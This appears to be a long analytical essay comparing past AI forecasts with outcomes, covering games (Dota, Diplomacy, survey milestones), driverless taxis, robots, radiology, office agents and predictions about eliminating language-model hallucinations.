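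Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, with each player controlling one of more than a hundred heroes. A match lasts about 45 minutes and, as in StarCraft, much of the map is hidden. The survey had no question about Dota 2, but in June 2018 OpenAI said it hoped to beat a top professional team that August at The International, the world championship, with a limited choice of heroes. Its program, OpenAI Five, lost both of its matches there. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to nil.

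OpenAI restricted that match to 17 heroes and removed items that let a player control extra units. Each additional hero would have multiplied the possible line-ups and required more training. OpenAI then let the public play the same restricted game online, and the program won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. The program succeeded eight months after OpenAI's target date, and only at the restricted game. The target was a company's public hope, not a median forecast, but it does not support the idea that people underestimated AI at Dota.

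### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe before the First World War. Its seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they can break their promises. A program can learn Go by playing itself because winning moves work against any opponent. In Diplomacy, programs that practise only with one another may settle on conventions that people don't share, and they don't learn to persuade anyone in English. Many researchers simplified the problem by studying a version of the game without messages.

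Meta's Cicero played the full game in an anonymous online league from August to October 2022. Over 40 games it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. The league allowed only five minutes for each round of negotiation, and its players were not the world's best, so the result is evidence of strong play but not of superhuman play. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues studied about two dozen further games with human players in 2024 and concluded that Cicero won through good strategy but was still poor at deception and persuasion.

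When Meta announced Cicero, it said that people had for decades viewed Diplomacy as a nearly impossible challenge for AI. Companies have an obvious reason to describe a problem that way after solving it. The 2016 survey did not ask about any negotiation game, and "nearly impossible" gives no date, so one can't say how early Cicero was. Cicero probably surprised many people, but a general sense of difficulty is too vague to count as an underprediction.

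### The survey's game questions

The survey had eight questions about games, including poker and StarCraft. As with the top-forty song, some researchers answered with a number of years and others with a probability. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves to get a combined median for both wordings.

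| Task | Median, years | Combined median, years | Chance within ten years | Levermore's ruling, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3 | 3.6 | 70% | Met |
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 4 | 3 | 90% | Not met |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from screen video | 5 | 6 | 70% | Not met |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 5 | 6.6 | 40% | Not met |
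| Beat the best Go players with no more practice games than they have had | 8.5 | 17.6 | 10% | Not met |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 8.8 | 50% | Not met |
| Play a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes | 10 | 12.4 | 25% | Not met |
| Explain a program's moves to a layman in any game it plays well | 10 | 10.2 | 30% | Met |

In Angry Birds, players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. Researchers have run a competition for Angry Birds programs for years, and the survey's respondents were more confident about this task than about any other game. They gave a 90% chance that AI would reach the milestone within six years, but Levermore found it still unmet more than six and a half years after the survey.

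Part of the explanation may be that the biggest laboratories put their effort elsewhere. The survey asked only what would be feasible for a well-funded laboratory, which nobody can observe directly. DeepMind might have been able to build a champion Angry Birds program in 2020 if it had spent as much on it as on StarCraft. Effort also makes Levy's Go forecast hard to judge, since it failed when a strong team decided to work on the game.

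The combined medians also weaken some of the evidence that the researchers were too optimistic. Levermore applied his cut-off of five and a half years to the first column, so he counted StarCraft and the 20-minute Atari task as errors. By the combined medians, Angry Birds was the only game overdue by February 2023. StarCraft and the Atari task became due later, within about a year of his review.

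Explaining moves, mainly a language task, was the only milestone in the table that Levermore found had arrived before its median date. His ruling is also open to question, because the survey asked for explanations that feel "concise and complete to a layman", and a language model may produce one that sounds right without describing how the program chose its move.

### How much practice the programs had

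The programs that beat strong human players learned from far more games than any person could play. AlphaGo's first network learned from 160,000 human games, and the network that evaluated positions learned from 30 million games that AlphaGo played against itself. Lee had probably played about 50,000 games in his life, according to the estimate included in the survey. OpenAI Five trained on about 45,000 years of Dota, and individual versions of AlphaStar trained on up to 200 years of StarCraft.

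The survey tested this difference by asking when AI would beat the best Go players after no more practice than those players had had. The answers depended heavily on the wording. Researchers who gave dates had a median of 8.5 years, but those who gave probabilities put the chance at 10% within ten years, 25% within twenty and 60% within fifty. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% after about 41 years. The first answer implies late 2025, counting the extra year that Levermore allowed, and the second implies the late 2050s.

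Later programs did need less practice, but still far more than Lee. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without any human games. It played about 29 million games against itself over 40 days and became stronger than all earlier versions of AlphaGo. KataGo, an open-source program from 2019, needed about 4.2 million games to become one of the strongest programs available, more than 80 times as many as Lee.

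The two questions about Atari's simple video games from the 1970s and 1980s show a similar contrast. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard test. Levermore did not count this as beating testers at all Atari games, and the console has hundreds more. If the 57 are enough, the milestone arrived about six years before the ten-year median, and the forecast was clearly too late. But Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play at normal speed, to reach the human score on every game.

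The other Atari question allowed 20 minutes of practice. The closest result near the median date was EfficientZero, which developers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere presented in 2021. It beat the human score on about half of 26 games after two hours of play, six times the practice the question allowed. However, the human scores came from an experienced tester, and the survey asked only about beating novices.

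Even with unlimited practice, programs sometimes succeeded later than forecast. Brundage gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2017 a program would score more than 120% of a professional tester's score on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game. Programs passed the human score only in 2018. The player must avoid several traps and fetch a key before scoring any points, so a program that starts with random moves almost never learns that it has done something right. Practice helps much more in Go, where every game ends with a winner. Brundage's forecast of typical scores across many Atari games was more accurate. In spring 2016 he extended the existing trend to forecast a median of 190% to 250% of human scores by the end of the year, and the two results he checked from late in the year fell near the ends of that range.

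### Unfamiliar games in 2026

Today's general-purpose models learn mostly from text and images, and can play many games without special training. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a long adventure game from the 1990s. An independent developer had built software to help it read the screen and find its way, and its first complete run took about 800 hours, compared with perhaps 30 for a person. The game was also familiar to the model, since the internet is full of guides to Pokémon.

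In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI handles new problems, released a harder test called ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small original games with no instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the aim. People could solve all of the games, but the leading AI models scored below 1% at release. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which gives little credit to players who need many more moves than a human, so a model can finish some levels and still score close to zero. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the March scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do in December.

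These games resemble the survey's task of playing a random computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes. They are if anything easier, since the survey included difficult commercial games. The median forecast for that task was mid-2026, or mid-2027 with the extra year. A few months before mid-2026, models that could write software and solve hard mathematics problems were still far worse than ordinary people at learning a simple new game. AI has taken longer to learn games quickly than to win them after long practice. The researchers had expected this too, giving the random-game task a 25% chance within ten years and StarCraft a 70% chance.

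### How much depends on Go

Go is the only one of the five games that forecasters clearly predicted several years too late. Poker arrived on time, and StarCraft arrived either on time or late, depending on the forecast question. The Dota system missed its developers' target, and no dated forecast shows how early Diplomacy was. Agent57 is the best other candidate for a result predicted too late, if its 57 Atari games count as all Atari games.

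The Go error was large, since what Coulom expected to take ten years took two or three. But Hut, Levy and Coulom were all wrong because of the same program from one company, so their forecasts count as one piece of evidence, not three, that people underestimate AI at games. A single model, Minerva, also made the 2021 MATH forecasts wrong, but forecasters later underestimated progress on other language and coding tests too, so the evidence of underestimation is stronger for math, language and coding than for games.

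The forecasts for poker and StarCraft may have been more accurate than those for Go partly because of AlphaGo. Both the survey and Brundage's forecasts came after the Lee match, when machine learning researchers had just seen how quickly AI could master a hard game. Researchers asked in 2014 might have given much later dates for poker and StarCraft too. If so, forecasters would have been underestimating progress in games generally, and would have corrected this after AlphaGo's win, before recording their forecasts for the other games.

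## Driverless cars, robots and AI at work: what was promised and what arrived

Forecasts about AI in the real world involve two dates. The first is when a machine can do the task at all, and the second is when deployment begins, meaning regular use by customers or the public outside tests and demonstrations. A forecaster can be right about one date and years off on the other. Even after deployment begins, a driverless taxi service takes years to spread from one city to the next, whereas a program beats a Go champion on a particular day.

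### Promises about driverless cars

In the 2010s, technology companies and carmakers made competing predictions of the year cars would drive themselves. Five of the best-known forecasts came from leaders of Google, Ford, Lyft and Tesla.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public in some Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
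| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | Ford would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service | 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
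| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road | 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

All five predictions were too early. Brin came closest, predicting a first public service about three years too early. Zimmer was much further off, because he predicted that driverless cars would provide most of a national company's rides.

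These forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so they can't show how often executives were wrong. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has tracked a longer list. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks ruled that none of those had come true, even late. He doesn't count a car as driverless if remote staff sometimes help it, so a less strict judge might decide that a few of the 18 did come true.

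Some people doubted the executives at the time. Cringely (2019), in *Prediction 4 self driving cars wont happen this year*, expected the industry to struggle with legal liability for years. As a precedent he cited a self-driving harvester that, by his account, Caterpillar had ready in the mid-1990s but never sold because its lawyers would not allow it. With cars, the technical ability was late as well as the deployment, because a city street is much harder to drive on than a field. In 2019 nearly all self-driving cars on public roads still carried a person ready to take over.

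Companies sometimes withdrew driverless services after launching them. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city, San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and the company did not fully disclose what had happened. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed Cruise in December 2024.

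Tesla has missed even short-term targets. In October 2025 Musk said that the Austin service, which had started with 30 cars, would have 500 by the end of the year. By November he was talking about doubling the fleet. He had also named six more cities for 2025, but Brooks found no Tesla robotaxi service in any of them at the end of the year. Tesla is trying to turn a human-supervised driver-assistance system into one that needs no driver. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Waymo had called this approach a "false summit", although Waymo, as a competitor, is hardly neutral.

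### The service that arrived

At the end of 2025, Waymo carried passengers in five US cities: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It had promised to add five more in 2026 but added ten. Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened on 1 September, and Las Vegas followed within two weeks (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, 2026). Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) put the total at 15 in mid-November.

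It is not always clear when a robotaxi service opened in a city. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) described a gradual opening to people who had signed up in advance. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the service did not open to everyone with the app in San Diego and Tampa until 14 October.

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), although it suspended freeway trips in November. Most of the rides are in California. Using the state regulator's data, Hubbard (2026) calculated in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Growth was uneven, with an average of only about 288,000 a week in July and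 August.

Waymo's fleet has also grown quickly. Brooks quotes an estimate of about 1,800 cars in August 2025, and there were roughly 4,000 by October 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that the company wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026.

Waymo's plans still slip where it depends on permits. In London it is behind its own schedule, regardless of what its cars can do. It planned to start commercial rides there in September 2026, but by late August it had none of the three approvals it needed first: one government agency's listing of the vehicle as safe for self-driving, another's permit for passenger services, and Transport for London's consent.

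Whether the technical promise has been kept depends on how much human help a driverless car is allowed. When a Waymo gets stuck, remote staff advise it, for example to turn left instead of right, but the car still drives itself. Gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

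Brooks wrote in January 2026 that driverless taxis were believed to need remote help every few miles. But in Waymo's California figures for July to September, Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops over 33.3 million miles, or one every 206 miles and about four for every 100 rides. The figures may leave out some advice that cars receive without stopping. Still, at least 96 rides in 100 went without such a stop, close to what the executives of 2016 had described.

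Driverless taxis became capable and were deployed later than forecasters predicted, but deployment is now catching up. Profit is less certain, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California that quarter were driven without a passenger, and empty cars need remote help about as often per mile as cars carrying passengers.

### Forecasts of driverless rides

The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 were more cautious about driverless vehicles than executives were that year. Their median forecast was that AI would drive a truck better than a human by 2027, so that forecast is still open.

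Experts on the LEAP panel forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips in vehicles at Level 4 or above. A Level 4 car needs no human to take over within set areas and conditions. That share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert forecast of 7.3% for 2027, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives 20% for 2030. Superforecaster Dan Mayland predicted 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030.

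The two forecasts nearly agree for 2030 but assume different growth in the years before. To reach 7.3%, the share would have to triple every year until 2027, after which growth of about 40% a year would be enough. Mayland doubled the baseline every year. He thought his forecast might be too low if regulators were relaxed and Tesla converted its existing cars all at once, and too high if an accident set off a backlash. He suspected that other panelists had assumed deployment would keep pace with AI's abilities, even though companies have to deal with regulations city by city.

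A rough calculation favours Mayland so far. Waymo provided about 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024. If that corresponds to the 0.27% baseline and the market has stayed the same size, half a million rides a week is about 0.9% of US trips. Doubling each year from that baseline would give 1.1% by the end of 2026, and tripling would give 2.4%. Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, five times as many as in October. Even with that many cars, each giving as many rides as now, its share would be only about 4.5%. Unless Tesla or Amazon's Zoox adds many more rides, the experts' 2027 forecast will be too high.

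### A sceptic's record

On 1 January 2018, Brooks (2018) published a long list of his own predictions about cars, robots and space travel, with dates so that people could hold him to them. He promised to review the list every year until 2050. Most entries have the form "no earlier than" a given year.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops and limited hours in a major US city | 2021 | Waymo and Cruise went beyond this, with remote help |
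| Such taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 cities |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in its area | 2032 | Waymo has offered nearly this in San Francisco since 2024 |
| A robot that carries a package from a van into a house | 2025 for a demonstration, 2028 for deployment | Brooks knew of no plausible demonstration in July |
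| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Brooks knew of no solid demonstration of even one kind in July |

Brooks's clearest error is his forecast for taxis that can stop anywhere. He admitted that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" eight years before his forecast date. He put the forecast in a category he calls "hemming and hawing" instead of marking it wrong, because the cars have human help and don't always stop where the passenger wants.

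That defence became harder to sustain in July 2026, when Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, agreed to count services with remote operators towards his 50-city prediction because the meaning of "driverless" had changed. By that standard, Brooks, a prominent sceptic about deployment, set his 2032 date far too late, even though driverless cars are the technology most notorious for being predicted too early.

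In the same review, Brooks declared his 50-city prediction correct 18 months early. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and thought it could not multiply that by five in 2027. But Waymo has already reached 15, so getting to 50 would take a little more than threefold growth, as it achieved in 2026. Fifty cities by the end of 2027 is still unlikely, though less so than when Brooks declared himself right.

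"No earlier than" predictions are also easy to get right. They fail only if something happens early, so a forecaster who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have an almost perfect record. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) recognised this problem and considered using a separate colour for events that still hadn't happened years after his date. His list is good evidence that the executives were too optimistic, but weaker evidence that he chose his own dates well.

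Brooks says he was slightly too optimistic overall. He had hoped that by now a robot could deliver a package indoors, at least in a laboratory. He had also expected a conversational program with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and in January 2026 he marked that prediction as a failure. This seems harsh, since popular chatbots could by then draw on earlier conversations, though without the continuous understanding he wanted.

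One of Brooks's later predictions is still unresolved. In January 2023 he called self-driving taxis "decades away from profitability", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023). Three years later he put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year, but that figure doesn't show whether Waymo covers the cost of its cars and staff.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and ten years have now passed.

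Hospitals kept training radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, 4% more than in 2024. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015, though prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real increase was much smaller. Hospitals were also struggling to fill vacancies.

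Radiologists adopted AI too. US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, more than for all other medical fields combined. Most detect one condition or a few, such as a stroke on a brain scan, and they can do worse on images from a hospital whose equipment or patients differ from those in the training data. Mousa also cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, teaching, and talking to patients and other doctors.

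Hinton was partly right about the technology. Some models matched radiologists on narrow tasks within a few years, but no system could read every kind of scan as reliably as a radiologist by the end of his five-year forecast. His 2016 advice, which would have steered medical students away from a well-paid career, also assumed that better image reading would leave little for radiologists to do. But doctors may order more scans if AI makes them quicker to read. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

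### Office agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, such as booking a trip or fixing a program, instead of just answering a question. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The same month, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could click and type in a web browser, but it was slow and often needed help. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, said it made more sense to talk about a decade of agents than a year of agents.

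Programming was the main exception. When Brooks first used ChatGPT for a programming job, it gave him detailed instructions for using functions that did not exist. In January 2026 he wrote that specialised coding assistants had improved rapidly over the previous year and no longer caused programmers such problems. As of late 2026, many programmers use agents every day, and mathematicians have begun to use them too. In other offices, agents mostly do work that someone can check quickly or where a mistake does little harm, such as answering customers' routine questions.

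Altman was therefore about right on programming but at least a year early on most other office work, where agents' abilities and their deployment both came late. His error is hard to measure because he wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce.

The LEAP panel made a more precise forecast, though it covers all help from generative AI, not just agents. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. Panelists were shown a baseline of 2%, which was later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' forecast was nine times the baseline they saw, but only a little more than four times the revised midpoint. They might have given a higher forecast if they had known about the revision.

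### Laundry, LEGO and running

Besides folding laundry, the 2016 survey included two other physical tasks for robots: assembling LEGO and beating humans in a five-kilometre race. The median forecast for each was ten years. Robots could do none of the three tasks by February 2023, and Levermore concluded that robotics had progressed more slowly than the researchers expected. Progress since then has varied across the three tasks.

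The median forecast for a robot that could fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee was the end of 2021. In October 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot emptying a dryer and folding the clothes, but it was much slower than a person. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that humanoid robots in company videos still grasped objects painfully slowly, and that a person controlled them remotely whenever they handled objects at live demonstrations. Robots can now fold laundry, but there is no good evidence that they can match a shop worker. The forecast was years too early, and few homes have a machine that folds laundry.

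The LEGO task required general-purpose robot hardware to assemble any set from its instructions. In 2025 researchers at Carnegie Mellon had robot arms build small models from standard bricks, which is far easier than assembling a boxed set with hundreds of different parts. The milestone is probably still unmet. The median forecast was mid-2026, or mid-2027 with the extra year Levermore allowed, so the forecast is not yet clearly too early.

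The running forecast was very good. The survey asked when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. In April 2025 the fastest robot in a Beijing half-marathon took 2 hours 40 minutes, which many amateur runners could beat. A year later a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor won the same event in 50 minutes 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human world record. At that average pace it would cover five kilometres in just under 12 minutes, compared with the human road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds. The robot did not race the record holders over five kilometres, but it was fast enough to beat them almost exactly ten years after the survey.

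Robots can now run fast, but this has not led to useful work. To deliver packages, a robot would have to climb unfamiliar steps, open a door and put the parcel down, and Brooks thinks deployment is unlikely this decade. He argues that the robots that dance and somersault in videos have been trained for one particular floor. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, but some makers of humanoids have also tried to lower expectations. The head of one humanoid company, however, has predicted that humanoids will be in 10% of US households by 2030. Brooks predicts that the hands of robots in regular use will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands after 2036.

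## Predictions that language models would stop hallucinating

In 2023 some leaders of AI companies predicted that language models would soon stop hallucinating, that is, presenting false statements as fact. These predictions were too optimistic, even though the fault is in the software and fixing it required no permits or new machines. Overprediction therefore extends beyond cars and robots to software.

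### What people predicted

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the chatbot company Inflection, wrote in June 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". He could have meant the start or the end of 2025. In *Agents of action*, a forecast for 2025, he predicted only that AI would be "way smarter and more accurate".

Sam Altman made his prediction the same month, at a university in Delhi. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes, had told him that a made-up ingredient could be a serious problem. Altman replied that OpenAI would get hallucinations "to a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that "at that point we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will …*). That put his deadline between December 2024 and June 2025. Basheer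 (2023), in *“We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem,” Says Sam Altman*, reported a stronger promise from the same visit, to "fix" the problem in perhaps a year or two. O'Brien's longer quotation includes Altman's hedges, so it is fairer to judge his prediction by that version.

In April 2024, Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* reported a similar forecast from a former Google researcher. "Solvable" is a weaker claim than "solved", since a problem can be solvable for years before anyone solves it.

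Others thought the fault was permanent. The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien, "This isn't fixable." She accepted that models might become accurate more often, but expected the remaining errors to concern obscure matters, where readers would be less likely to notice them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that models that write one piece of a word at a time could not be made factual without a major redesign. He reasoned that each piece has some chance of introducing an error, so a long answer will probably contain one.

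At some point before the end of 2025, the play-money prediction market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* stood at 8%. If that estimate dates from 2023, the crowd was much more sceptical than the company heads, but an estimate made just before the deadline would be only weak evidence of this.

### Answers from memory

A model's error rate depends so much on whether it answers from memory, searches the web, or works from a document the user supplies that no single figure can show whether the forecasts were right.

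SimpleQA, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests memory with about 4,000 short factual questions. As OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains, each answer counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the models in the original comparison could not browse the web. PersonQA asks about facts concerning people. OpenAI chose both tests to provoke hallucinations, so their rates are much higher than a typical user would see. In April 2025, near the end of Altman's two years, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gave these results for two new models and an older one, o1:

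| Test | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| PersonQA, correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |

The hallucination rate on PersonQA doubled from o1 to o3. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims, both true and false. If the rates are shares of all questions, o3 attempted about 29 more questions per 100 than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the result deserved so much coverage, and pointed out that OpenAI had published few details of PersonQA. But o3 also showed no improvement on SimpleQA, which is public.

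The next generation of models guessed much less often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small model in the GPT-5 family, on SimpleQA. The older model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. It got no more questions right than o4-mini, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers because it declined to answer about half the questions. It was also better at choosing which questions to answer, since 46% of its attempts were correct, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

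Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, calculates the hallucination rate differently in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, as arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains. It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, so a model that answered almost every question correctly could still score badly. In June 2026 the rates were 28% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, 48% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

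By November the best result was far lower. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported a 4.2% rate for a Google model that was still unreleased, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the definition stayed the same in the benchmark's new version, the model gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all the questions. This is one model on one test, but it suggests that a model can answer many questions correctly and still rarely give wrong answers to the rest.

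### Everyday questions and web search

OpenAI also tests its models on prompts written to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with an AI grader that checks claims against the web. Aigazine reported that the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the last released in December 2025, made incorrect claims in 1.1%, 1.5% and 0.8% of cases. The share of responses with at least one major error was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. Aigazine described the improvement as 30% to 40%, which is about right for the fall in major errors from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the fall from GPT-5 was only about 21%.

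In September 2026, OpenAI reported a harder test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), using conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the mistake a user had flagged. This kind of test somewhat favors new models because it consists of cases that older ones got wrong. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reported that a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, cut the error rate on OpenAI's internal tests from 53.6% to 16.7%. OpenAI also tested Terra on flagged conversations, according to its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If Blake's figures come from that test, they are weak evidence of how often Terra makes mistakes in ordinary use.

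Web search should help most with facts that a model has never learned. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that some models were close to 100% accuracy on SimpleQA. Search is the most likely reason, since models did badly on it from memory. Results on other questions vary widely. Blake cites a study by First Page Sage, a marketing firm, in which web search combined with longer reasoning lowered the hallucination rate to 8.6%. 張 (2026), in *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* ("Has the AI hallucination problem really been solved?"), cites a February 2026 study in which even the best model averaged 30.2% with search turned on. The two figures probably differ more because of the questions and definitions used than because of the models, so they don't show a trend.

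### Faithfulness to a document

The lowest published hallucination rates come from summarisation tests, in which a model needs no outside knowledge and every error can be checked against the text. In 2025 the best models on a leaderboard run by Vectara, a search-software company, added unsupported claims to fewer than 2% of their summaries of short documents. When Vectara introduced longer and more difficult documents late that year, several leading reasoning models had rates above 10%. So by Suleyman's deadline, the best models had nearly stopped adding unsupported claims to summaries of short texts, but still added them to summaries of long ones.

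Reasoning helps with some errors of this type. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, it answered either 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably found the single D. Reasoning models are also a problem for LeCun's argument, which works only if a model can't recover from a wrong step. They still write one piece at a time, but they can check and correct their work.

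### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who file AI-written documents without checking them leave a public record of hallucinations. Voss reports that by June 2026 a tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving invented citations, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

The count of court cases, which rose eightfold, measures the harm from invented citations, and that harm can grow even while models' error rate falls. More lawyers use AI than a year earlier, opponents and judges know to check for invented citations, and some of the filings came from older or free models. According to Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"), a study by Stanford researchers found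 that the newest models hardly ever made up references to scholarly papers.

Businesses have had the same trouble. 張 describes a KPMG report on AI agents in which only five of 45 citations pointed correctly to their sources. But the same article cites a ChatSee.ai analysis of more than 10,000 AI failures in companies, in which hallucinations caused fewer than 10%. Failures to carry out a task or pass it to a person made up 31.1%. Because these are shares of failures, the small share for hallucinations might reflect either fewer hallucinations or more failures of other kinds as companies gave agents more work.

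### Why training on text produces errors

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They show that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in that text were true.

Their proof compares writing with a sorting task. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half false ones picked at random. A language model can sort the pile if we label a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The sorting can go wrong in two ways:

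- If a false statement ends up labelled valid, the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it.
- If a true statement ends up labelled invalid, the model gives it too little probability. All the probabilities must add up to one, so the missing part has to go elsewhere, and most of it goes to false statements because they vastly outnumber true ones.

Each kind of statement makes up only half the pile, so the combined result has a factor of two:

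error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could imitate the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones.

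A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can know a person's birthday only if it has seen it. To estimate how many birthdays a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts small corrections, which lower the guaranteed minimum to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples.

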